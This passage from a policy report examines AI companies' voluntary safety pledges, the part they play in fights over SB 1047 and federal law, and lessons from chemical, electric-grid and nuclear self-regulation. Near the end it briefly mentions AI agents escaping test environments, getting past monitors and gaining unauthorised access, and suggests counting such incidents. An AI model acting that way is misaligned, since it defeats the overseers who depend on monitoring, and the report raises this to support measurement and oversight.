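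METR relies on donations so that the companies don't pay it, but donations would be a fragile basis for evaluating every developer each year. The accord's signatories will mostly have to pay their evaluators, so it matters who hires them. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could do the hiring, and a reviewer it picked would be less beholden to the company's managers. However, Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August risk report.

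Staff need written rules on what they may tell an evaluator, and some protection if they follow them. A company can provide the rules on its own, but the protection is worth much more if someone outside the company can enforce it, which is why auditors rely on law rather than their clients' goodwill.

AI companies could copy another audit rule without waiting for Congress. A listed company that dismisses its auditor must tell the SEC within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. The auditor then states in a letter whether the company's account is correct. An AI company could promise the same whenever an evaluator's access ends, including when a contract expires. If OpenAI made that promise before Apollo's four months are over, both sides would give their reasons for any decision not to renew.

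## How voluntary pledges are used in the argument over binding law

Opponents of a bill can point to companies' promises to hire an auditor or admit evaluators and argue that companies are already doing what it would require. Forestalling regulation means promising or adopting voluntary measures so that a law seems less needed. This can be a trick, but the public may also benefit if the measures are real.

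### What a campaign costs

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) give an economic explanation of how companies can prevent a law by regulating themselves. People who want a law have to organise, raise money and lobby, and they may still lose. If companies do enough voluntarily before the campaign begins, the law would add too little to justify the expense.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that campaigners value a law at 100, that it has a 30% chance of passing, and that pursuing it takes effort they value at 20. The expected benefit is 30, which is more than 20, so they campaign. Now suppose companies already deliver 40 of the 100 voluntarily. The law would add only 60, so the expected benefit falls to 18, which is less than 20. The campaigners stop and keep the 40.

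| What companies do | Gain from campaigning, as campaigners see it | Their choice | What they end up with on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 − 20 = 10 | Campaign | 10 |
| Promise 40 and deliver it | 18 − 20 = −2 | Stop | 40 |
| Promise 40 and deliver nothing; campaigners believe them | 18 − 20 = −2 | Stop | 0 |
| Promise 40 and deliver nothing; only legislators believe them | 15 − 20 = −5 | Stop | 0 |

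In the second row everyone may be better off, including the companies, which avoid a law they dislike. In the third row the campaigners have given up a real chance of a law for nothing. The fourth row varies the original model and shows that an empty promise can stop a law even when the campaigners know it is empty. Legislators take the promise seriously, so the chance of a law falls from 30% to 15% and campaigning is no longer worthwhile.

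Companies that only want to avoid a law have little reason to deliver more than they need to. In this example, that is just over 33, about a third of what the law would bring.

Doubt about whether a company will keep its pledge can lead campaigners to continue pushing for a law. Suppose the law would deliver 100 units of benefit, the pledge would deliver 40 if kept, and the campaign has a 30% chance of success. If campaigners think there is an 80% chance that the company will keep its pledge, they value the pledge at 32. The law would then add 68, so the expected gain from campaigning is 20.4, and they continue. At 90%, the expected gain falls to 19.2, which in this example is too little to justify continuing. A company that keeps its pledge therefore benefits from letting someone check, because proof can end a campaign that would otherwise have continued.

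Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found that American firms cut their toxic releases as the threat of regulation grew. They measured that threat by membership of conservation groups. If AI companies behave the same way, their promises should be strongest while a law looks likely and may weaken once the threat has passed.

### SB 1047: one pledge, two arguments

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause critical harm and put safeguards in place, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. They would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely, and a new state board would have overseen developers.

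The White House pledges were a year old by then, and people on both sides of the debate used them. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), business groups urged legislators to vote no on SB 1047, writing that the country needed a national approach, "which is why many of our members have signed on" to the White House commitments. Two weeks later the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and other business groups asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. They again cited their members' support for the commitments and offered to back "something similar in California" the next year, but wrote that "the solution is not SB 1047".

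This is a documented case of a pledge being used to argue against a law. The Chamber argued that the pledges were part of a federal effort that a state law would fragment, not that they made all rules unnecessary. Even this narrower argument was weak, because the pledges were not federal rules and the officials who collected them had called them a bridge to government action. The Chamber also pointed to President Biden's executive order, which President Trump rescinded less than five months later.

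OpenAI (2024) made a similar case in a letter to Wiener from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, and listed the White House commitments among the steps it had already taken. He also wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" Biden's executive order, which "included a series of voluntary commitments". Companies do not sign executive orders, and they had made the commitments three months before the order was issued. Kwon added that the provisions had "reinforced our existing practices", a modest claim for promises he was offering as part of the alternative to a law.

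Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was slightly unfair, because Kwon had objected to giving state agencies the job of enforcing safety protocols against weapons risks. But Kwon's letter was mostly about which government should act, with very little on whether the required precautions were sensible.

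Wiener used the same pledges to argue for the bill. In his office's press release on its passage, he said the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". He implied that a law requiring the same things should be a small burden for companies that had meant their promises.

In an August letter, Anthropic (2024) counted required safety protocols among the main benefits of California's AI bill because they resembled the frameworks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had adopted voluntarily, while some other companies still had none. In an earlier letter, Anthropic had asked legislators to remove or change the bill's "broad pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state act before a model had hurt anyone. It became more supportive only after the bill was amended. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Elon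 Musk also cautiously supported the bill, while Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it.

Many opponents of the bill made arguments that didn't rely on the pledges. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported that Meta told lawmakers the bill would deter innovation, and that Google wrote it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and said they duplicated federal efforts. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, wrote in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that the science of testing models was too immature to support the bill. She also feared that developers would stop releasing open models if held liable for what others did with them.

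In his message vetoing the bill on 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not mention the companies' pledges. He also rejected part of the Chamber's argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

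The pledges were part of the lobbying, but there is no sign that they persuaded the governor. They may have had some influence in private meetings, and a public veto message is not a full account of his reasons. After the veto, Wiener said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

### The 2025 push to override state laws

After SB 1047 failed, the industry's supporters in Washington tried to stop states from passing such laws at all through federal pre-emption, in which a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject. When Congress pre-empts state rules, it usually replaces them with a federal standard. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws but did not create a federal safety standard to replace them. The Senate removed the ban from the bill on 1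 July by 99 votes to 1.

AI companies have used voluntary measures to argue both for and against binding law. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested to the White House that companies could voluntarily share what they learned, and access to their models, with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. That June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in The New York Times against a proposed ten-year ban on such laws. He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published their safety policies, but that their incentives to do so might change as models grew more powerful, so he wanted a law to keep them publishing.

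The politicians who wanted to override state laws mostly gave other reasons. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke of sparing start-ups from complying with many different states' rules, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026). Others pointed to competition with China. Companies were also publishing safety frameworks that year, but that doesn't show the whole campaign was meant to forestall regulation. Still, if the House's ban had become law, those frameworks would have been nearly the only rules written for frontier models in the United States, whatever legislators had intended.

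Further attempts in Congress met opposition from both parties. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to sue states over "onerous" AI laws and to limit some of those states' federal funds, including money for broadband. It made exceptions for state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and state purchases of AI. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and SB 53 took effect in California a few weeks later.

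In June 2026, Trump issued an order asking companies to share new models with the government before release. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that barely a day later the industry was lobbying Congress harder about the patchwork of state laws, and that companies hoped the order would strengthen their case. This time the voluntary scheme was an argument for a federal law, though one that would also override state laws. One person familiar with the industry's thinking complained that states were "getting out ahead of the federal preemption".

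### The Senate on the day of the accord

House Speaker Mike Johnson argued against government intervention two weeks before the White House Accord. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of AI companies on 15 September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down." David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to "go ahead" and regulate themselves, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

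Sacks had a point, since a chief executive who thinks development is too fast can slow down his own company. But a company that slows alone falls behind rivals that don't, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause. Several of the companies were asking for a rule that would also bind their competitors, which a voluntary decision cannot do.

On 29 September Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier model developers would have to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release, adopt safety plans, and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger. In July, by contrast, Demis Hassabis had proposed voluntary access for "up to" 30 days.

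Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects, as Belmore (2026) explained in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. The bill did not yet have a number, so Warner almost certainly did not expect it to pass that day, and the objection does not indicate how many senators would have voted for it.

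Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported Cruz's objections to the bill. He said it would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also said that federal standards must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", that the country was in a race with China, and that Congress should not legislate hastily. He did not cite the accord or argue that the companies' promises were enough. He was working on his own bill about catastrophic risks from AI with Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

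The accord didn't cause that bill's troubles either. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, by Everett and Gold (2026), appeared before dawn on the day of the signing and reported that, according to Cruz and Klobuchar, no committee would take up the bill before the November election. Two weeks earlier John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, had said he saw no solution that would get a vote. Trump had called the issue a "hoax" and written that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies.

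The accord played a documented part in the House. Outside the White House that afternoon, Johnson would not commit to any legislation and did not describe what he wanted in a future law. He talked instead about a "statement of principles" from the industry, with "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review". Trump answered "Because they're outstanding people" when reporters asked him why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves.

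Johnson had held this view before the accord existed, and the companies' promise gave him a better example to support it. He had also helped to bring the promise about. On 15 September he told reporters that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House. Two politicians who opposed a law called the meeting that produced the promise, and some of the companies that signed had been asking them to legislate. This differs from the economic model, in which companies offer voluntary measures to head off a law they fear.

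Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked on the Senate floor whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history will voluntarily regulate themselves". Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was more sympathetic to industry rules. He wanted companies to work out how they could regulate themselves, and Congress then to turn some of that into law, with consequences for companies that fell short. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, similarly welcomed the testing that the administration was already doing informally and wanted a law to ensure that it continued.

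This is the best argument for letting pledges come first, and California had already shown that this approach can work. SB 53 turned companies' voluntary safety frameworks into a legal duty. But those frameworks existed by 2024, and binding duties followed only because state legislators kept pushing after the veto. Tillis's plan depends on similar persistence in Congress.

Voluntary steps did not satisfy supporters of a law. Soon after Amodei and Sam Altman promised to admit outside evaluators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, and 19 other organisations wrote to the Senate. They called the companies' promises a step forward but said these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory government standards, and for Congress to leave strong state laws in place. After Cruz's objection, Warner also said he would keep pushing his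 bill. AI resembles the last row of the table more than the second, because campaigners still want the law and the outcome depends on whether legislators such as Johnson think the companies have done enough.

### Companies that ask for binding rules

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) is strong evidence against the idea that AI companies make promises only to avoid laws. In it, the company wrote that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments". It cited the White House pledges again, this time as a foundation for federal law. It also named three state laws as models (SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315), although in 2024 it had argued that frontier safety was not a matter for states.

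Eight days later, Amodei went further in an essay, as did Anthropic in a policy framework. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's. Developers would have to submit their models to outside testing, and the government could block or reverse a release. He wrote that Anthropic had earlier supported only transparency laws because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, but that "now the risks are clearly here". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

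The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is the main bipartisan proposal. In September, OpenAI supported the bill's requirement for independent audits, the first time the company had backed a specific federal mandate for outside examination. It has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

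| | OpenAI's June plan | Anthropic's June plan | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside examination | Yearly audits; a government evaluation before release once the testing centre is ready | Mandatory testing and at least one independent evaluator, which publishes a review | An independent organisation judges whether safety protocols are strict enough |
| Can the government stop a release? | No | Yes, for four catastrophic risks | No such power reported |
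| State laws | Override those on the same risks once a federal framework is in place | Override them only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's plan | Override those on AI development for three years |

The OpenAI plan is weaker than it first appears. The government's testing centre, CAISI, could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the company could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out that the requirement would therefore be limited by CAISI's capacity, which is small. It also warned that Congress could override state laws years before the testing methods and certified assessors needed for the new rules were ready.

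OpenAI might answer that it asked for both together, and that its plan puts pre-emption after the federal framework. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that by September the company wanted more, including mandatory tests of a model's alignment before release. She observed that a company asking for regulation is "usually asking to be regulated in a particular way". This is also true of Anthropic, which wants the power to block releases to come with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. That is understandable after the overnight shutdown of two of its models in June. Critics also accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own lead.

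A company that has an interest in a rule can still be right about it. Whether its support is believable depends more on what the company gives up or risks by offering it. Calling for a federal law carries little risk when nobody expects one to pass, and in September Trump was leading the opposition to the executives' requests for oversight, according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). Backing a specific provision of a specific bill is more credible, because legislators can quote it later. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is more credible still, because the bill became law and now binds the company.

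The accord is milder than what OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for. Less than three weeks after asking Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned, OpenAI signed a text that says it "may make sense" to turn the controls into law over time. Anthropic signed it too. A joint statement has to be acceptable to its most reluctant signatory, so the wording may reflect Meta's views more than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. But Johnson could still quote the accord as the industry's position.

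An aide to Trahan called the promises to admit evaluators an important signal but said that the following weeks would decide whether they became rules for the whole industry, according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026), which relayed a report by Politico.

### Where the money goes

Political spending offers a harder test of these statements, but the records are limited. Companies that lobby the US federal government must report how much they spend and which bills they discussed, but not which side they took. OpenAI's reported federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. The increase shows that it cared more about federal policy, but not whether it wanted stricter or weaker rules. Letters from trade associations also obscure individual companies' positions. The California Chamber wrote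 that "many" of its members had signed the White House pledges, but didn't say which of them wanted SB 1047 vetoed.

Donations are easier to interpret because the groups that receive them take sides in particular elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The fund says it favours a single national framework rather than no rules. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

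Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave his own money to the fund, and his politics do not bind the company. Still, seven months after the fund singled out Bores, OpenAI named Bores's law as a model for Congress, and three months later Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI. Bores signed the letter asking the Senate for binding standards.

Anthropic's spending matches its public position more closely. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation is a stronger signal than an essay because it cost much more, though a sceptic can say that Anthropic is paying for rules that would suit it.

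## Self-regulation in chemicals, electricity and nuclear power

Politicians who want AI companies to regulate themselves are recommending something other industries have tried for decades. American chemical makers, electric utilities and nuclear plant operators each set up their own scheme after a disaster. Researchers have measured how the chemical scheme affected pollution and accidents, a blackout exposed the weaknesses of the electrical one, and the nuclear one is probably the best argument for self-regulation.

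### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant at Bhopal in India and killed thousands of people. American chemical companies found that the public blamed all of them. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that people who didn't live near a plant didn't distinguish between companies. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched the Responsible Care programme and required every member to take part.

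Members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, pointed out that the codes prescribed practices rather than results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside had to check it. The association had never expelled a member for falling short. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another, which may also be a problem for SAFA.

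American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since 1987. King and Lenox used these reports to study 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, calculated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years, but non-members improved faster after 1989 while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have shifted the attention of campaigners and customers to the companies outside it.

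The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so this test had little data. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did no good. They also acknowledged that members might have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

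A harder problem is that companies chose whether to join. A company that was struggling to cut its pollution might have joined for advice or to deflect criticism, in which case the programme did not cause its slow progress. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to get round this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if Dow joined because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey, its Louisiana plant would become a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. They also used whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

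A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside it. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of cuts.

That figure is less certain than its precision suggests. The method assumes that companies don't apply what they learn about cutting pollution at one plant to their other plants, though many presumably do. An earlier version of the work, circulated by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger as *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no significant average effect on pollution per employee. It is safer to say that two teams used different methods and neither found a benefit to the air and water.

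The result for accidents was the opposite. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants. They still estimated savings of $180 million a year.

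King and Lenox wrote that the chemical companies had organised to protect a shared reputation, not the environment itself. This may partly explain why one programme failed on pollution and succeeded on accidents. An explosion makes the news and costs the company a great deal of money, while lawful emissions usually do neither. If this explanation is right, self-regulation works best on harms that the public notices and the company pays for, which companies already have some reason to prevent.

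### When the association brought in outside auditors

In 2002 the industry responded to the first critical findings in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, saying it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. Andrew King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report had credited his and Michael Lenox's work with a direct role in reforming Responsible Care. From 2005 every member had to pass an audit by an accredited independent firm and renew its certificate every three years.

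According to most critics, Responsible Care had lacked outside auditors. The programme ran for years without them and then for years with them, which makes it unusually useful for thinking about AI.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change, using chemical plants outside the programme as a control, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) did the same for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

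The most likely reason is that the auditors checked companies' management systems and did not require any particular level of emissions. According to a 2013 draft of the emissions study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, a company had to show that it had a system for setting goals and pursuing them. A company with modest goals and orderly procedures could therefore pass.

There are other possible reasons. By 2002 government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for an auditor to add. A study that finds no effect may also have missed a small one. Audits of management systems have done better elsewhere. The draft also reviews research on ISO 14001, a general environmental standard that works in much the same way. The two most systematic comparisons found that certified plants cut their pollution more than uncertified ones.

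Outside assessors under the White House Accord will have much the same job, since they will check controls that each company designs for itself. The chemical industry's experience gives little reason to expect much from these assessors.

### Electric reliability before and after 2007

Electric utilities in most of the United States and Canada are connected through the power grid, so a mistake at one can black out its neighbours. After a blackout across the Northeast in 1965, the industry founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). From 1968, NERC wrote rules for running the grid and relied on reciprocity, peer pressure and mutual self-interest to get utilities to follow them.

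The central rule was a good one. It required operators to run the system so that it could survive the sudden loss of any single generator or line, even the most important one. After a failure, they had at most 30 minutes to make the system able to survive another.

On 14 August 2003 three high-voltage lines in Ohio failed after the utility FirstEnergy let trees grow too close to them. FirstEnergy's alarm system had broken down, so its operators did not notice the failures or the growing load on the remaining lines. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario, and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

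The two governments investigated, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) lists seven rule violations that NERC had identified. MISO and PJM, two of the organisations in the table, coordinate the grid across many utilities.

| Who | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | Did not return its system to a safe state after the first major line failed |
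| FirstEnergy | Did not adequately tell its neighbours about the emergency |
| FirstEnergy | Did not use its analysis tools to assess the state of the system |
| FirstEnergy | Had monitoring equipment that could not properly alert its operators |
| MISO | Did not notify other coordinators of potential problems |
| MISO | Used out-of-date data to run the system in real time |
| MISO and PJM | Had no joint procedure for a problem near their shared boundary |

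NERC could not punish any of this. Its audits were irregular, and utilities did not have to act on the results. The task force also found several NERC rules so ambiguous that FirstEnergy could read them as allowing inadequate practices, and NERC had no rule defining how to manage trees near power lines. OpenAI made a similar defence in 2026, when it called the wording of its own safety framework ambiguous.

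By 2003 NERC itself was asking Congress for mandatory rules. Voluntary rules had suited an industry in which one company generated, transmitted and delivered the power in its own area. Restructuring had since split those jobs among competing companies, so peer pressure had less effect. Official reports had described this problem since 1998, but Congress acted only after the 2003 blackout.

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 allowed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to choose one organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. FERC gave NERC the role on 20 July 2006. NERC proposed 107 standards, and FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007) approved 83 of them that March. They became enforceable on 18 June 2007, almost four years after the blackout and 39 years after the industry set up NERC.

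The maximum fine was initially $1 million a day, according to NERC's *Milestones*. The eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* now lists it as $1,584,648 per violation per day, so a utility that leaves one violation uncorrected for 30 days could owe up to $47.5 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

In 2007, the standards became enforceable with penalties and subject to FERC's approval, but the industry body still wrote them. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025) describes this design as a novel way of using industry self-regulation. Google's June 2026 design for an AI standards body is similar.

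It is hard to establish whether mandatory standards made the grid more reliable. McAllister and Dawson (2010), in *Restoring Faith in the Bulk-Power System*, noted that no outage like those of 1965, 1977 and 2003 had occurred where a company was in full compliance. This is weak evidence. Those outages were 12 and 26 years apart, so three years without one prove very little, and investigators can usually find a broken rule after a large failure. NERC's own review of its first three years concluded that reliability had improved, but *NERC Today and Tomorrow*, in Public Utilities Fortnightly, argued that it was too early to judge.

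Some years later a former president of the Energy Bar Association argued more bluntly in Public Utilities Fortnightly that the standards had had "little measurable impact on reliability" and could prevent or reduce relatively few outages. He may be right about ordinary outages, most of which come from storms and local faults. But the standards exist mainly to stop the rare failure that spreads, and there have been too few of those to measure the standards' effect on them.

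In February 2021 a winter storm froze power plants in Texas and cut off power to more than four million homes and businesses. NERC had guidance on preparing plants for cold weather, but following it was still voluntary, which may have contributed to the failure. Such preparation has since become mandatory.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year the American companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another, because they feared that another accident anywhere would finish the whole industry. *Hostages of Each Other*, by Joseph Rees (1994), is the standard study of the institute.

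About every two years, INPO sends a team to inspect each plant for a couple of weeks. Many of the inspectors are engineers and managers on loan from other operators, so they know the work and where people cut corners. INPO then grades the plant. Its reports are confidential, which makes staff more willing to talk frankly but means the public can't check the results.

The chief executives hear the grades at a private annual meeting, in front of the heads of the other companies. A chief executive whose plant does badly has to face people who believe they could lose their own plants because of his. Responsible Care also relied on embarrassment in closed meetings, but its members compared grades they had given themselves.

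A bad grade also costs money, because the insurance company the operators jointly own, which requires INPO membership, considers the grades when it sets premiums. A plant manager who wants money for repairs can therefore show the finance department what delaying them will cost.

INPO's oversight is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses every reactor and can order it to shut down. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox reported that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Although INPO had done this only twice, every operator knew it could do so again.

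Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The record is mostly consistent with that, because emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer during the 1980s and no American plant has had another accident like Three Mile Island. But researchers cannot test INPO as they tested Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted that in concentrated industries almost every company joins such a programme at the same time, which leaves no non-members for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, so INPO's effect is hard to separate from the NRC's.

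INPO's inspectors, like the government's, failed to notice that acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers found the hole in 2002. The plant belonged to FirstEnergy, the utility whose lines started the 2003 blackout.

### How far the lessons carry over to AI

The small number of AI companies is an advantage for self-regulation. About 1,500 firms made chemicals in the United States during King and Lenox's study, and only 130 of them belonged to Responsible Care in 1990. Six companies signed the White House Accord. In a group that small, each member can watch the others, and one or two may care enough to contribute more than their share. But every American nuclear operator needed a licence from the same agency, which gave it a reason to join the industry's scheme. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no comparable reason to join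 an American one.

AI companies also compete more fiercely than nuclear utilities did. A nuclear utility in the 1980s sold power in its own territory at prices set by regulators, so it lost nothing by teaching a weaker operator how to run a reactor. King and Lenox gave this as one reason INPO had an easier task than Responsible Care. Voluntary rules in the power industry also became less reliable as competition grew. Anthropic cited competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause.

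It is harder to judge how far AI developers share a reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observed that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which gives companies a reason to act together but also tempts each one to leave the work to the others. A disaster caused by one company's model would probably lead to strict rules for all of them. After a less serious failure, a rival can gain, because a customer who loses confidence in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic the same day. Customers of Three Mile Island's owner could not switch so easily, and the chemical companies could not persuade the public to tell them apart.

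A joint scheme can also make companies look more alike than they are. King and Lenox called this a "smoke screen" that lets a poor performer benefit from the group's reputation. Anthropic and xAI signed the same accord, although they were at opposite ends of the Future of Life Institute's grades.

AI compares worst with these industries on measurement. King and Lenox could find fault with Responsible Care only because a law required each factory to report its emissions every year, whether or not it belonged to the programme. They wrote that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies have no general duty to publish how often their agents escape a test environment or get past a monitor, so outsiders depend on what each company chooses to disclose.

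The worst harms that people fear from AI are rare, like the great blackouts, so waiting to count them is not a useful way to measure safety. Nuclear operators count smaller warning signs, such as emergency shutdowns. AI companies could similarly count cases of unauthorised access by their agents per million sessions. The difficulty, which King and Lenox raised about emissions, is that the company that looked hardest would report the most incidents and seem the most dangerous until someone from outside checked how hard the others were looking.

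None of the older schemes had to keep up with a technology that changes as fast as AI. A chemical company's certificate lasts three years and an INPO grade about two, which suits plants that change little in that time. An AI company may release several models between inspections that far apart. Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety policy in less time than passed between the 2003 blackout and enforceable grid standards. NERC still drafts and updates the grid's technical rules, and the power to impose fines has stayed in place as those rules changed.

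King has since written that effective programmes discipline their members with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that they often use third parties to check compliance. AI has plenty of campaign groups and is beginning to have the third parties, but it mostly lacks an equivalent of the NRC, which had the power to shut a plant if INPO brought it a bad report. If SAFA starts work as the press has described it, the nearest equivalents would be the European Commission's AI Office and the US Commerce Department, both of which have some power to take a model off the market. SAFA's founders would have to decide in advance whether it may send either of them a report that one of its funders would rather keep private.

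## What the law can do when a public promise is broken

No AI law requires companies to keep the promises they made at the White House or in Seoul. A company that breaks one can still be taken to court, because older laws on advertising, share sales and contracts apply to AI companies. Most of these laws punish false statements, not changes of mind. A company that openly withdraws a commitment, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, therefore faces much less legal risk than one that quietly stops following a commitment but keeps advertising it.

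### Deceiving customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under a policy it has followed since 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and to affect what they choose. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Only the FTC can sue under this ban, so customers can complain to the agency but need another law to sue the company themselves.

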